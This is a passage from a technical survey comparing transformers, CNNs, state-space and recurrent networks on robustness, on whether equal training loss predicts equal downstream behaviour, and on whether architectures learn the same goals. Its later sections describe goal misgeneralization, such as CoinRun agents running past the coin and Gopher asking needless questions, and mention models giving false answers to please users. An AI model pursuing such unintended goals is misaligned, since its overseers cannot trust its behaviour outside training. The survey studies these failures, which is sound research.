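|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.9% | 36.9% | 36.4% |
| Swin-T | 80.9% | 34.0% | 28.9% |
| VMamba-T | 82.3% | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.1% | 37.7% | 46.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 41.7% | 51.3% |
| Swin-B | 83.1% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| VMamba-B | 83.8% | 41.5% | 51.2% |
| MambaVision-B | 84.0% | 42.0% | 52.7% |

On natural shifts, the state-space models and ConvNeXt are within a point of one another at each size. Swin is two to four points behind, partly because it is slightly less accurate to begin with. Under the weak attack, the small state-space models have a clear lead, but the larger versions do not. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found that VMamba was more robust to attack than transformers but that its robustness scaled poorly with size. Under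 a stronger attack, every model in Malik and colleagues' comparison fell to almost zero, as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had.

After adversarial fine-tuning, the ranking depended on the dataset. VMamba did best and ViT worst on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and so give few patches, ViT did better than VMamba.

*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares attention, Mamba and a simplified form of attention after the same self-supervised pretraining. Attention had the highest ordinary accuracy, followed by Mamba. Mamba was competitive on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and similar robustness tests, but the models differed in ordinary accuracy, so their robustness scores cannot isolate an effect of architecture.

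### How much the family label predicts

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, concludes that ViTs often handle natural distortions better than CNNs but are just as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The advantage on natural distortions holds over older CNNs such as ResNet-50, but not over ConvNeXt or Wang and colleagues' modified networks. CNNs used to combine ReLU, small filters, an overlapping stem and light augmentation, while transformers differed on all four. When researchers varied these features separately, they found that the features accounted for most of the difference in average robustness.

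No single set of features is best for every purpose. A smooth activation function helps against the attack used in training. The newer convolutional stem gives small models the best protection against unseen attacks, but it helps less than a patch stem on natural shifts. For the CNN in Wang and colleagues' table, a convolutional stem left the ImageNet-C error at 49.0, while a patch stem reduced it to 43.8. Choosing a stem by adversarial tests alone could therefore produce a model that is less robust to noise and blur.

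Knowing whether a model is a transformer or a convolutional network is still more useful for predicting which images it gets wrong than how many. Malik and colleagues tested other models on images altered to mislead ViT-B. ViT-S, also a transformer, classified 53.8% of them correctly, while ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, classified 82.0% correctly, although the two are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. Using a model with a different architecture to check another's answers could therefore catch some attacks that a model of the same kind would miss, at least when the attacker has not targeted both models.

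Even here, "transformer" is too broad a category. On images altered to fool Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T was 71.5% accurate and ViT-S was 80.7% accurate, so Swin shared more weaknesses with a CNN than with another transformer. ConvNeXt is partly modelled on Swin, and both combine local detail in stages, whereas a plain ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Differences in pretraining may also contribute.

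The larger ViT's lead on unseen attacks is the best remaining evidence that attention itself could matter. So far, theory does little to explain that lead. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) says that existing comparisons of the two families mostly measure performance and do not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. Training a large isotropic ConvNeXt alongside a ViT of the same size, with several seeds, would directly test whether attention matters.

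## Does equal training loss mean equal performance on new data?

An image classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs is usually a good predictor of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between the two on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The same trend held across different architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If language models followed a similar trend, and it were exact, two architectures that performed equally on ordinary data would also perform equally on new data.

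### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned such a trend into a measure. They collected 204 models and fitted a curve, β, to those without special training for robustness. For any accuracy on ordinary images, β gives the accuracy on shifted images that a standard model would typically have. For a model f,

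Effective robustness(f) = accuracy of f on shifted images − β(accuracy of f on ordinary images)

Suppose standard models that score 76% on ordinary images typically score 40% on shifted ones, and those that score 80% typically score 45%. A model that scores 76% and 45% has an effective robustness of 5 points, but one that scores 80% and 45% has none, because 45% is typical for standard models with the same ordinary accuracy.

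A model can also rise above the curve by getting worse at ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention causes. Few of their models improved on both measures, and none improved greatly on both.

If CNNs and transformers lie on the same curve, architecture has no effect at equal accuracy. A strong correlation doesn't quite establish this, because when accuracies range over tens of percentage points, models can lie close to a line even though some with equal ordinary accuracy differ considerably on new data. For example, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were nearly level on ImageNet but nine percentage points apart on ImageNet-A.

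The correlation also depends on the kind of shift. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. It can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Shortcut features can cause this, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can too.

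### From one loss to another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar relationship in language models. They used loss instead of accuracy, and compared each model's loss on one set of text with the same model's loss on another. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), a shifted power law generally fitted well:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

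- L_x is the model's loss on dataset x, such as held-out web pages.
- L_y is its loss on dataset y, such as the correct answers to exam questions.
- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on x and y that a model could reach with unlimited size and unlimited data of the kind it trained on.
- K and κ are fitted numbers that set the height and the bend of the curve.

Halving the avoidable loss on x, L_x − E_x, divides the avoidable loss on y by 2^κ. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 200 to 800 checkpoints for a typical curve. They estimated E_x and E_y from how each loss fell with more parameters and data, then fitted K and κ.

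The benchmarks included MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The benchmark loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer given the question, so it can fall before the model chooses the right answer more often.

### Changing one factor at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama transformers and Mamba state-space models, the largest with 417 and 420 million parameters. They trained on three text datasets: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and The Pile (a varied mixture, here without its copyrighted parts). They also analysed public models, including transformers with up to 20 billion parameters and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion.

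The researchers call the study a causal analysis because they intervened on the training. They changed one factor, such as the data or the architecture, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. If the curve moved, the changed factor was the cause. This reasoning is weaker for the public models, which other developers had trained, because the researchers could match data, tokenizer and architecture, but not every detail of training.

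The measure of how far a curve moved was the area between the old curve and the new one over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Counting loss per byte of text makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

| Factor changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

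Dividing by the width of the interval gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for a change of data and 0.01 for a change of architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not list a figure for changing only the seed, but swapping a transformer for an SSM moved the curve no further than changing the learning rate or the model size.

The results are less uniform in a direct comparison of the largest Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion training tokens. Lower losses are better.

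| Training data | Model | Held-out text of the same kind | The Pile | ARC-Easy | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

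Changing Llama's training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers its average benchmark loss by 0.74, while Llama and Mamba never differ by more than 0.16. But architecture can matter more on single benchmarks. With FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 lower than Llama's, although their losses on held-out text are equal. That gap is almost as large as the 0.52 drop in Llama's ARC-Easy loss from the change of data. A slightly smaller pair of models showed a similar gap, but with C4 and The Pile the gap was small or reversed.

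Mamba also had the higher loss on The Pile in all four pairs trained on other data, by 0.08 to 0.17. The Pile includes a lot of code and technical writing, in which names and phrases often recur, so the gap may arise because Mamba is worse at copying. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not investigate this.

They did find one group of public transformers that lay clearly off the expected curve. This may be because of weight tying, where a model uses the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Weight tying is part of the architecture as defined here, so a small design choice may matter more than the change from attention to a state-space layer. They did not test this explanation either.

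Because architecture had a small overall effect, they suggest that different architectures may learn similar representations, much as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. They leave open whether the models also behave alike.

### How far the result extends

All the outcomes in this study are losses on general text or capability benchmarks, and none measures refusal, honesty or learned goals. A model that assigns a high probability to the correct answer in an exam might still give a false answer to please a user, and pretraining loss is weak evidence about whether it would.

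The models the researchers trained themselves were also small, with at most about 20 training tokens per parameter. The power law fitted Mamba's loss on the harder ARC questions even though its accuracy on them never rose above chance. We therefore can't infer from equal losses while accuracy is still at chance that two architectures would gain the ability to answer these questions at the same point.

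In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. Models with the same loss performed about equally on 12 tasks. On MMLU and mathematical word problems, all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. This extends the result to much larger models, but only for differences in size, because the architecture and data stayed the same.

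Extrapolating from small models is also risky because task performance often doesn't scale predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

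Later work has nevertheless adopted the main idea. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and tests it on two kinds of transformer that place their normalization layers differently. Accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both. However, the models had only 4 to 134 million parameters, and the two designs are far more alike than a transformer and an SSM.

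The closest larger-scale test of different architectures is Merrill and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid. During training, the hybrid matched the transformer's final MMLU score before it matched the transformer's loss on web text. It had therefore probably passed that score by the time the losses were equal, so the two models do not seem to follow exactly the same curve of MMLU score against loss.

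Other scores point the opposite way. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid had the lower loss on web text. It scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and on a set of question-answering tasks (66.8 against 68.5). After further training on selected data, it was ahead on all of these. Each architecture had only one full pretraining run, and gaps of two or three points are within the range Allen-Zhu found between seeds of a smaller model.

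Architecture has a clearer effect on how much training a model needs to reach a given loss. Using matched runs with models of up to about a billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer with 1 billion parameters needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size to reach the same loss. At 70 billion parameters, they project that it needs 1.9 times as many.

### Copying and recall

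An average loss can hide a weakness at copying, as it did for Li and Merrill's recurrent model. If a fraction p_g of tokens belongs to group g, and the model's average loss on that group is L_g, then

L = Σ p_g · L_g

A gap on a small group of tokens therefore barely changes L, and the tokens that a model can predict by copying from earlier text are one such group.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that models with a fixed-size state must fail to copy long enough strings. Suppose a string has n tokens, each drawn at random from an alphabet of D symbols, so there are Dⁿ possible strings. After reading the string, the model has only its state to work from. If the state can take M different values, the model can produce at most M different copies, so

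P(correct copy) ≤ M / Dⁿ

Perfect copying therefore requires at least n · log₂ D bits of state. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. It can copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputting the token that came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this for very long strings, as long as the short sequences it searches for do not repeat.

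The proof does not explain failures on short texts, because a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. To test what models learn in practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, until all of them did so perfectly. As the strings grew beyond 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined much more slowly.

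Besides attention, the way the transformers encoded token positions strongly affected their accuracy on longer strings. One with an encoding designed for copying stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Mamba also handled longer inputs perfectly in a lookup task where the search key came before the text. It could keep the key in its state and ignore everything that did not match.

The same weakness appeared in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, all trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity. But when the models had to look up a number in a phone book with at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). Mayilvahanan and colleagues included public models from both families in their analysis, so a close match in benchmark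 losses did not rule out a large difference in recall.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how little this difference contributes to the average loss. They trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, which also have a fixed-size state, with about 340 million parameters each. Tokens that completed a rare two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the text made up 1.7% of all tokens. The linear-attention models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's on these tokens, and the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats on the rest.

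Multiplying the gap by 1.7% gives a contribution of only 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average loss. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.008 reported earlier across seeds of a language model of similar size. One of the four, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), had a lower average loss than the transformer but was worse at recall.

The same arithmetic applies to rare behaviour of any kind. If two models differed by 2 nats on one token in ten thousand, their average losses would differ by 0.0002 nats. Equal loss is therefore very weak evidence that two models behave alike in situations that are rare in the training text, which could include many of the situations that matter for safety.

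The format of the question can also make the gap look small. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether models gave the replacement. When asked the original question, the transformer gave the replacement in 16.4% of cases and KDA in 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

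### Limited memory or limited practice?

At ordinary text lengths, the main obstacle seems to be what models learn from their training data. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to recall pairs of items and found that capacity grew in proportion to state size. From this they predicted that a layer the size of those in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. A layer of DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

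A full DeltaNet language model made little use of this capacity after ordinary training. Given a 2,048-token passage followed by a second copy of it, the model predicted 56% of the tokens in the copy, compared with 95.4% for the transformer. With a passage twice as long, DeltaNet predicted about 50%, roughly its accuracy without having seen the passage. Fine-tuning on copying raised its copying accuracy to 99.8% but lowered its accuracy at predicting text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%.

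A gentler change to the training recipe worked better. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the text and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context. On average, the four linear-attention models became 18.5 points more accurate at extracting facts from documents, but their perplexity worsened by 2.0. The loss gap with the transformer closed on rare sequences repeated over long distances.

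That comparison is with a transformer trained in the ordinary way. The transformer also improved with the new recipe, so the architectures may still differ when both use it. But the result shows that much of the original gap came from the combination of architecture and data. Ordinary text provides little training signal for long-distance recall, and attention learns it far more readily from such text.

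### What attention adds to a hybrid

Hybrid models avoid most of the recall problem. In a test by Merrill and colleagues, models had to retrieve one entry from a list of bits. A purely recurrent model was 83% accurate with 64 entries and 68% with 128, while a hybrid was perfect at every length tested. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). Both models used the same method to extend their context.

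In hybrid models, the attention layers appear to do the retrieving. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested hybrids by having them read a text, then erasing either the attention record or the recurrent state before asking a question. It concludes that the recurrent state does not work as a memory the model can look things up in.

Hybrids and transformers still differ on other kinds of token. Li and Merrill compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 on the same texts and found that the hybrid's advantage was larger on content words (0.038 nats) than on function words such as "the" and "of" (0.024). The advantage almost disappeared on long repeated sequences. In a separate test, the models read a description of two people or objects with different attributes and later had to match them correctly. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while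 the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. A hybrid and a transformer with equal average loss may therefore be well matched on recall but not on keeping track of which person or object has which attribute.

### Equal loss, different results after further training

All these comparisons test models right after pretraining or after training on the task in question. But developers usually adapt a pretrained model, and then its internal representations matter as well as its predictions. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how useful those representations are.

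The researchers generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers to fill in missing tokens, then froze them and trained a simple classifier on their internal activity to identify hidden grammatical symbols at two places in a sentence's structure. Identifying the symbols at each place is a separate task, called A and B here.

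| Source of the representations | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities gives the worst results even though it has the best possible loss. Larger transformers also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by up to 6.9 points. Models kept improving on the later tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling.

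Liu and colleagues trace these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. They prove that noise in stochastic gradient descent pushes a model towards flatter solutions once its loss is as low as possible. In another of their tests, the deliberately harmed transformer was less than half as flat as the standard one and 5.5 points less accurate.

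These experiments used simplified data, and one of the training methods was designed to cause harm, so we can't infer from them how large the gaps would be in ordinary language models. They also did not compare transformers with SSMs. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on later tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss, which suggests that architecture can have a similar effect.

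The results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured losses without further training. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every benchmark answer will have identical benchmark losses, even if one has representations that are much less useful for fine-tuning.

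## Do different architectures learn the same goal from the same training?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a reward, such as points in a game. The reward can be consistent with more than one goal, just as the labels on ordinary photographs are consistent with classifying by shape or by texture. Two agents can therefore earn equal rewards in training but pursue different goals when the situation changes.

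### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents were feedforward networks, with no recurrent memory, that chose moves from the pixels on the screen. They learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm.

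The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. Training with different seeds gave the same behaviour. The coin had some influence, because the agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

This failure occurred even though the training levels varied greatly. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. A few informative levels had a large effect, as in the two-feature example.

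Small separations may not be enough, though. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour mattered more than shape, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

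In one experiment, a single agent learned two different targets from the same reward. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. They conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. The two also have different training objectives, so this is not evidence about architecture.

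### Two solutions that agree in training

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the problem for any learning system. Training selects parameters θ for a function f_θ by means of a score s on the training data. Misgeneralization can occur when there are two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, for which

s(f_θ₁, D_train) and s(f_θ₂, D_train) are both high, but f_θ₁ and f_θ₂ differ on D_test

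Training can produce either of the two, depending on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial parameter values, as in other cases of underspecification. Architecture contributes to these biases and also determines which functions the network can compute.

Only some of these failures count as goal misgeneralization. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which Shah and colleagues provisionally define as being able to do it well after a little tuning. Its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal. An agent that gets stuck because its view is turned upside down has lost a capability instead. The training feedback must also be correct, which rules out emergent misalignment, where the fine-tuning examples are bad.

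Langosco and colleagues propose a test for telling the two failures apart. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of a set of possible goals with how probable it is under an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path where the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

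Shah and colleagues' definition also covers language models. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which the examples did not rule out.

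### Two rules for forming a question

Researchers have compared architectures most carefully on language tasks where the training examples fit more than one rule. To turn "The dogs do sleep" into a question, a learner can move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Do the dogs sleep?" But for "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", the first rule, which depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure, gives "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?", while the second, which depends on linear order, gives "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?"

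In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on questions where the rules give different results. They counted how often the first word of the output was the main auxiliary. Nearly all other outputs began with the first auxiliary, so a low score means the network had learned the linear rule.

Most of the networks were recurrent. The simple recurrent network (SRN) updates its memory at every word, while the GRU and the LSTM add gates that control what the memory keeps. Some versions also used attention to refer back to parts of the input, selected either by content or by location alone. The table gives medians over 100 seeds.

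| Network | Whole sentence correct, ordinary test | Hierarchical first word, separating test |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, content-based attention | 100% | 64% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 100% | 17% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 98% | 5% |
| Same LSTM with bounded memory | 98% | 43% |
| Tree-structured GRU with correct parses | 96% | 99% |

The first three networks scored identically on the ordinary test and had the same training data, yet they learned different rules. A much smaller change to the architecture also had a large effect. A standard LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, and keeping them between −1 and 1 raised the hierarchical score from 5% to 43% without changing accuracy on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unbounded values make counting easier, and a network that counts words can more easily use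 their positions.

A network's preference for hierarchy on one ambiguous task may be a poor guide to its preference on another. In a second task, the networks had to change "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The verb could agree with its subject (*zebra*, so *swims*) or with the nearest noun (*yaks*, so *swim*). Every ordinary recurrent network that learned this task followed the nearest noun, with hierarchical scores of 0% to 4%. The SRN with content-based attention, which had scored 64% on questions, scored 0%.

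Only the tree-structured network learned the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 94% on the second. It combines words in the order given by a parse tree, which shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The researchers supplied the correct trees, so this network had information that the others lacked. Both the architecture and this information were needed to learn the rule. With trees that always branched to the right, the network's scores fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU given the correct grouping as brackets in the text scored only 35% and 0%.

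A control experiment confirms that these are inductive biases, not limits on what the networks can compute. A sequential GRU and a tree-structured GRU both learned either question rule perfectly when the training data clearly supported it.

Extra data could also override the preference. The researchers trained a sequential GRU on the ambiguous tense task together with unambiguous question formation, using similar sentences for both. Its hierarchical score on the tense task rose from 4% to 99%. They suspect that the added data helped because it contained examples of correct verb agreement, not because it taught the question rule. When they instead made the tense task unambiguous and question formation ambiguous, the hierarchical score on question formation stayed at 1%.

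### Longer training can change the rule

Transformers at first seemed to learn the linear rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, when accuracy on ordinary validation sentences levelled off. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five depths. At the best depth, average accuracy on separating questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to almost 90%. On the tense task it rose from below 50% to almost 80%.

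The early and late versions of each network have the same architecture, data and seed, and roughly the same ordinary accuracy. So training length, which is part of the training recipe, can reverse a conclusion about what an architecture tends to learn. Architecture still mattered in these experiments. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but networks with very few or very many layers rarely or never did.

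Averages across seeds can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 seeds of each transformer configuration on question formation, varying the depth and the mix of training sentences. Performance was bimodal, with seeds falling into two clusters. Changing the architecture may therefore mainly change the share of seeds in each cluster. If q is an architecture's true share in one cluster, the standard error of the share measured with n seeds is √(q(1 − q)/n). With ten seeds and q near one half, that is 16 percentage points, so a difference of two or three seeds between depths could easily be due to chance.

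The training data also affect which rule a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied 50 seeds and found that the composition of the data drives transformers towards one rule or the other. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) recounts Mueller and Linzen's finding that pretraining on Wikipedia or on speech to children, before the ambiguous task, made transformers prefer hierarchical rules. Speech to children had this effect with far less text.

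Architecture can also encourage the hierarchical rule without parse trees or pretraining. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack to a transformer, an SRN and an LSTM. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one removed, which suits phrases nested inside other phrases. The network learns from the sentences alone when to add and remove items. One version keeps track of many possible groupings of the words at once.

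Transformers with this version generalised best across several tasks in English and German. On separating questions, one of the stack-augmented networks got the whole question right 32% of the time on average, while ordinary networks in earlier work typically scored 0%. The tree-structured network of McCoy and colleagues reached 69%, but it was given the correct trees.

### When a single example fits several rules

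Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, made the ambiguity more extreme, often training on a single example. They compared an LSTM, a CNN for text and a transformer, each with 100 seeds, on four artificial tasks:

- Counting: the one example maps 40 copies of *a* to 40 copies of *b*. For other input lengths, a network can match the length or always output 40.
- Multiplying: 20 copies of *a* become 40 of *b*. A network can double the input length, add 20 to it or always output 40.
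- Nesting: in four examples such as *aaaabaaaa*, the answer is the middle symbol, which is also the fifth. Inputs of other lengths separate the two rules.
- Composing: the network learns translations for 40 symbols, and for 36 of them it also learns that *thrice* means repeating the translation three times. With the other four, it can apply *thrice* or ignore it.

The table shows the rule each architecture favoured and the share of seeds that followed it perfectly. The LSTM in the table has attention.

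| Task | LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Match the length (99%) | Always 40 (98%) | Always 40 (97%) |
| Multiplying | Double (98%) | Always 40 (100%) | Always 40 (100%) |
| Nesting | Middle symbol (30%) | Fifth symbol (100%) | Middle symbol (69%) |
| Composing | Apply *thrice*, weakly (0%) | Apply *thrice* (75%) | Ignore *thrice* (82%) |

Where few seeds follow any rule perfectly, Kharitonov and Chaabouni use description length to find the preference. They reveal the test answers that a rule predicts, a few at a time, and retrain the network after each step. The description length is, up to a constant,

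L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ, the examples already revealed)

A smaller L means the network gave the rule's answers higher probability. On the nesting task, the LSTM's L was 26 nats for the middle-symbol rule and 57 for the fifth-symbol rule, so it favored the middle-symbol rule, as the transformer did. The CNN favored the fifth-symbol rule, with an L of almost zero, compared with 203 nats for the middle-symbol rule.

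These differences between architectures that fit the same examples are large and far exceed the variation between seeds. When the researchers changed the number of layers and the sizes of the networks, the favoured rule switched in only 3 of 136 settings. One of these switches affects the table, because the transformer leaned towards applying *thrice* when it had a wider input representation. The comparison also does not isolate convolution from attention, because the CNN had its own attention layer and encoded positions differently from the transformer.

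The strength of these preferences depended on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The main experiments used 50% dropout. On the nesting task, 69% of transformers followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly at this setting, compared with 100% at 20% dropout and only 5% without dropout. The LSTM lost its preference without dropout. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think this explains why LSTMs had favoured the linear rule in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, which used 10% dropout.

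A network trained on one to four examples, or a few dozen, has little besides its inductive bias to guide what it learns, so these experiments probably show the effect of that bias near its strongest. They are weaker evidence about models trained on varied data.

### Sequences longer than any in training

A network trained on short sequences can learn a procedure that works at any length or one that works only on short inputs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared five architectures on this as part of a study of interpretability methods: a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU. It trained four-layer networks of each type, with four seeds each, on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 120 tokens.

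In the parity task, the network has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it has to track the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and in the bracket task, the number of brackets still open. The table gives accuracy at 120 tokens for three of the architectures, with standard deviations across seeds.

| | Parity | Permutation | Brackets |
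|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 61.6% ± 4.8 |
| Mamba | 77.3% ± 2.1 | 48.2% ± 0.7 | 52.4% ± 1.2 |
| Transformer | 66.6% ± 0.3 | 42.1% ± 1.2 | 37.4% ± 1.3 |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

Recurrent networks came first in all three tasks, state-space models second and the transformer last. Most of the gaps are many times the spread between seeds. On parity and brackets, the gap remained when Jiang tried recurrent networks with the same number of parameters as the others (about 830,000), and also when Jiang tried transformers with other ways of encoding position.

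If the transformer's parity score is an average over all positions, it is close to the 66.7% that a network would get by answering correctly for the first 40 tokens and guessing on the other 80, or (40 + 80 × 0.5)/120. The transformer therefore seems to have learned nothing about parity that carried over to later positions. A proof by Hahn, which Jiang cites, gives some reason to expect this. It shows that attention of fixed size cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

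The match in ordinary capability is less certain than the match in size. Jiang reports over 99% accuracy at the training length for the recurrent networks but gives no such figure for the others. On the permutation task, a simple classifier recovered the right answer from the transformer's last layer only about 93% of the time, so the transformer had probably not fully learned that task.

In an agent, guessing on long inputs would count as a loss of capability, not the pursuit of another goal. The result is therefore strong evidence that architecture affects which procedures a network learns, but only indirect evidence about whether it affects goals.

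### A hundred copies of one model

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested how much chance alone contributes by fine-tuning 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial parameters of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

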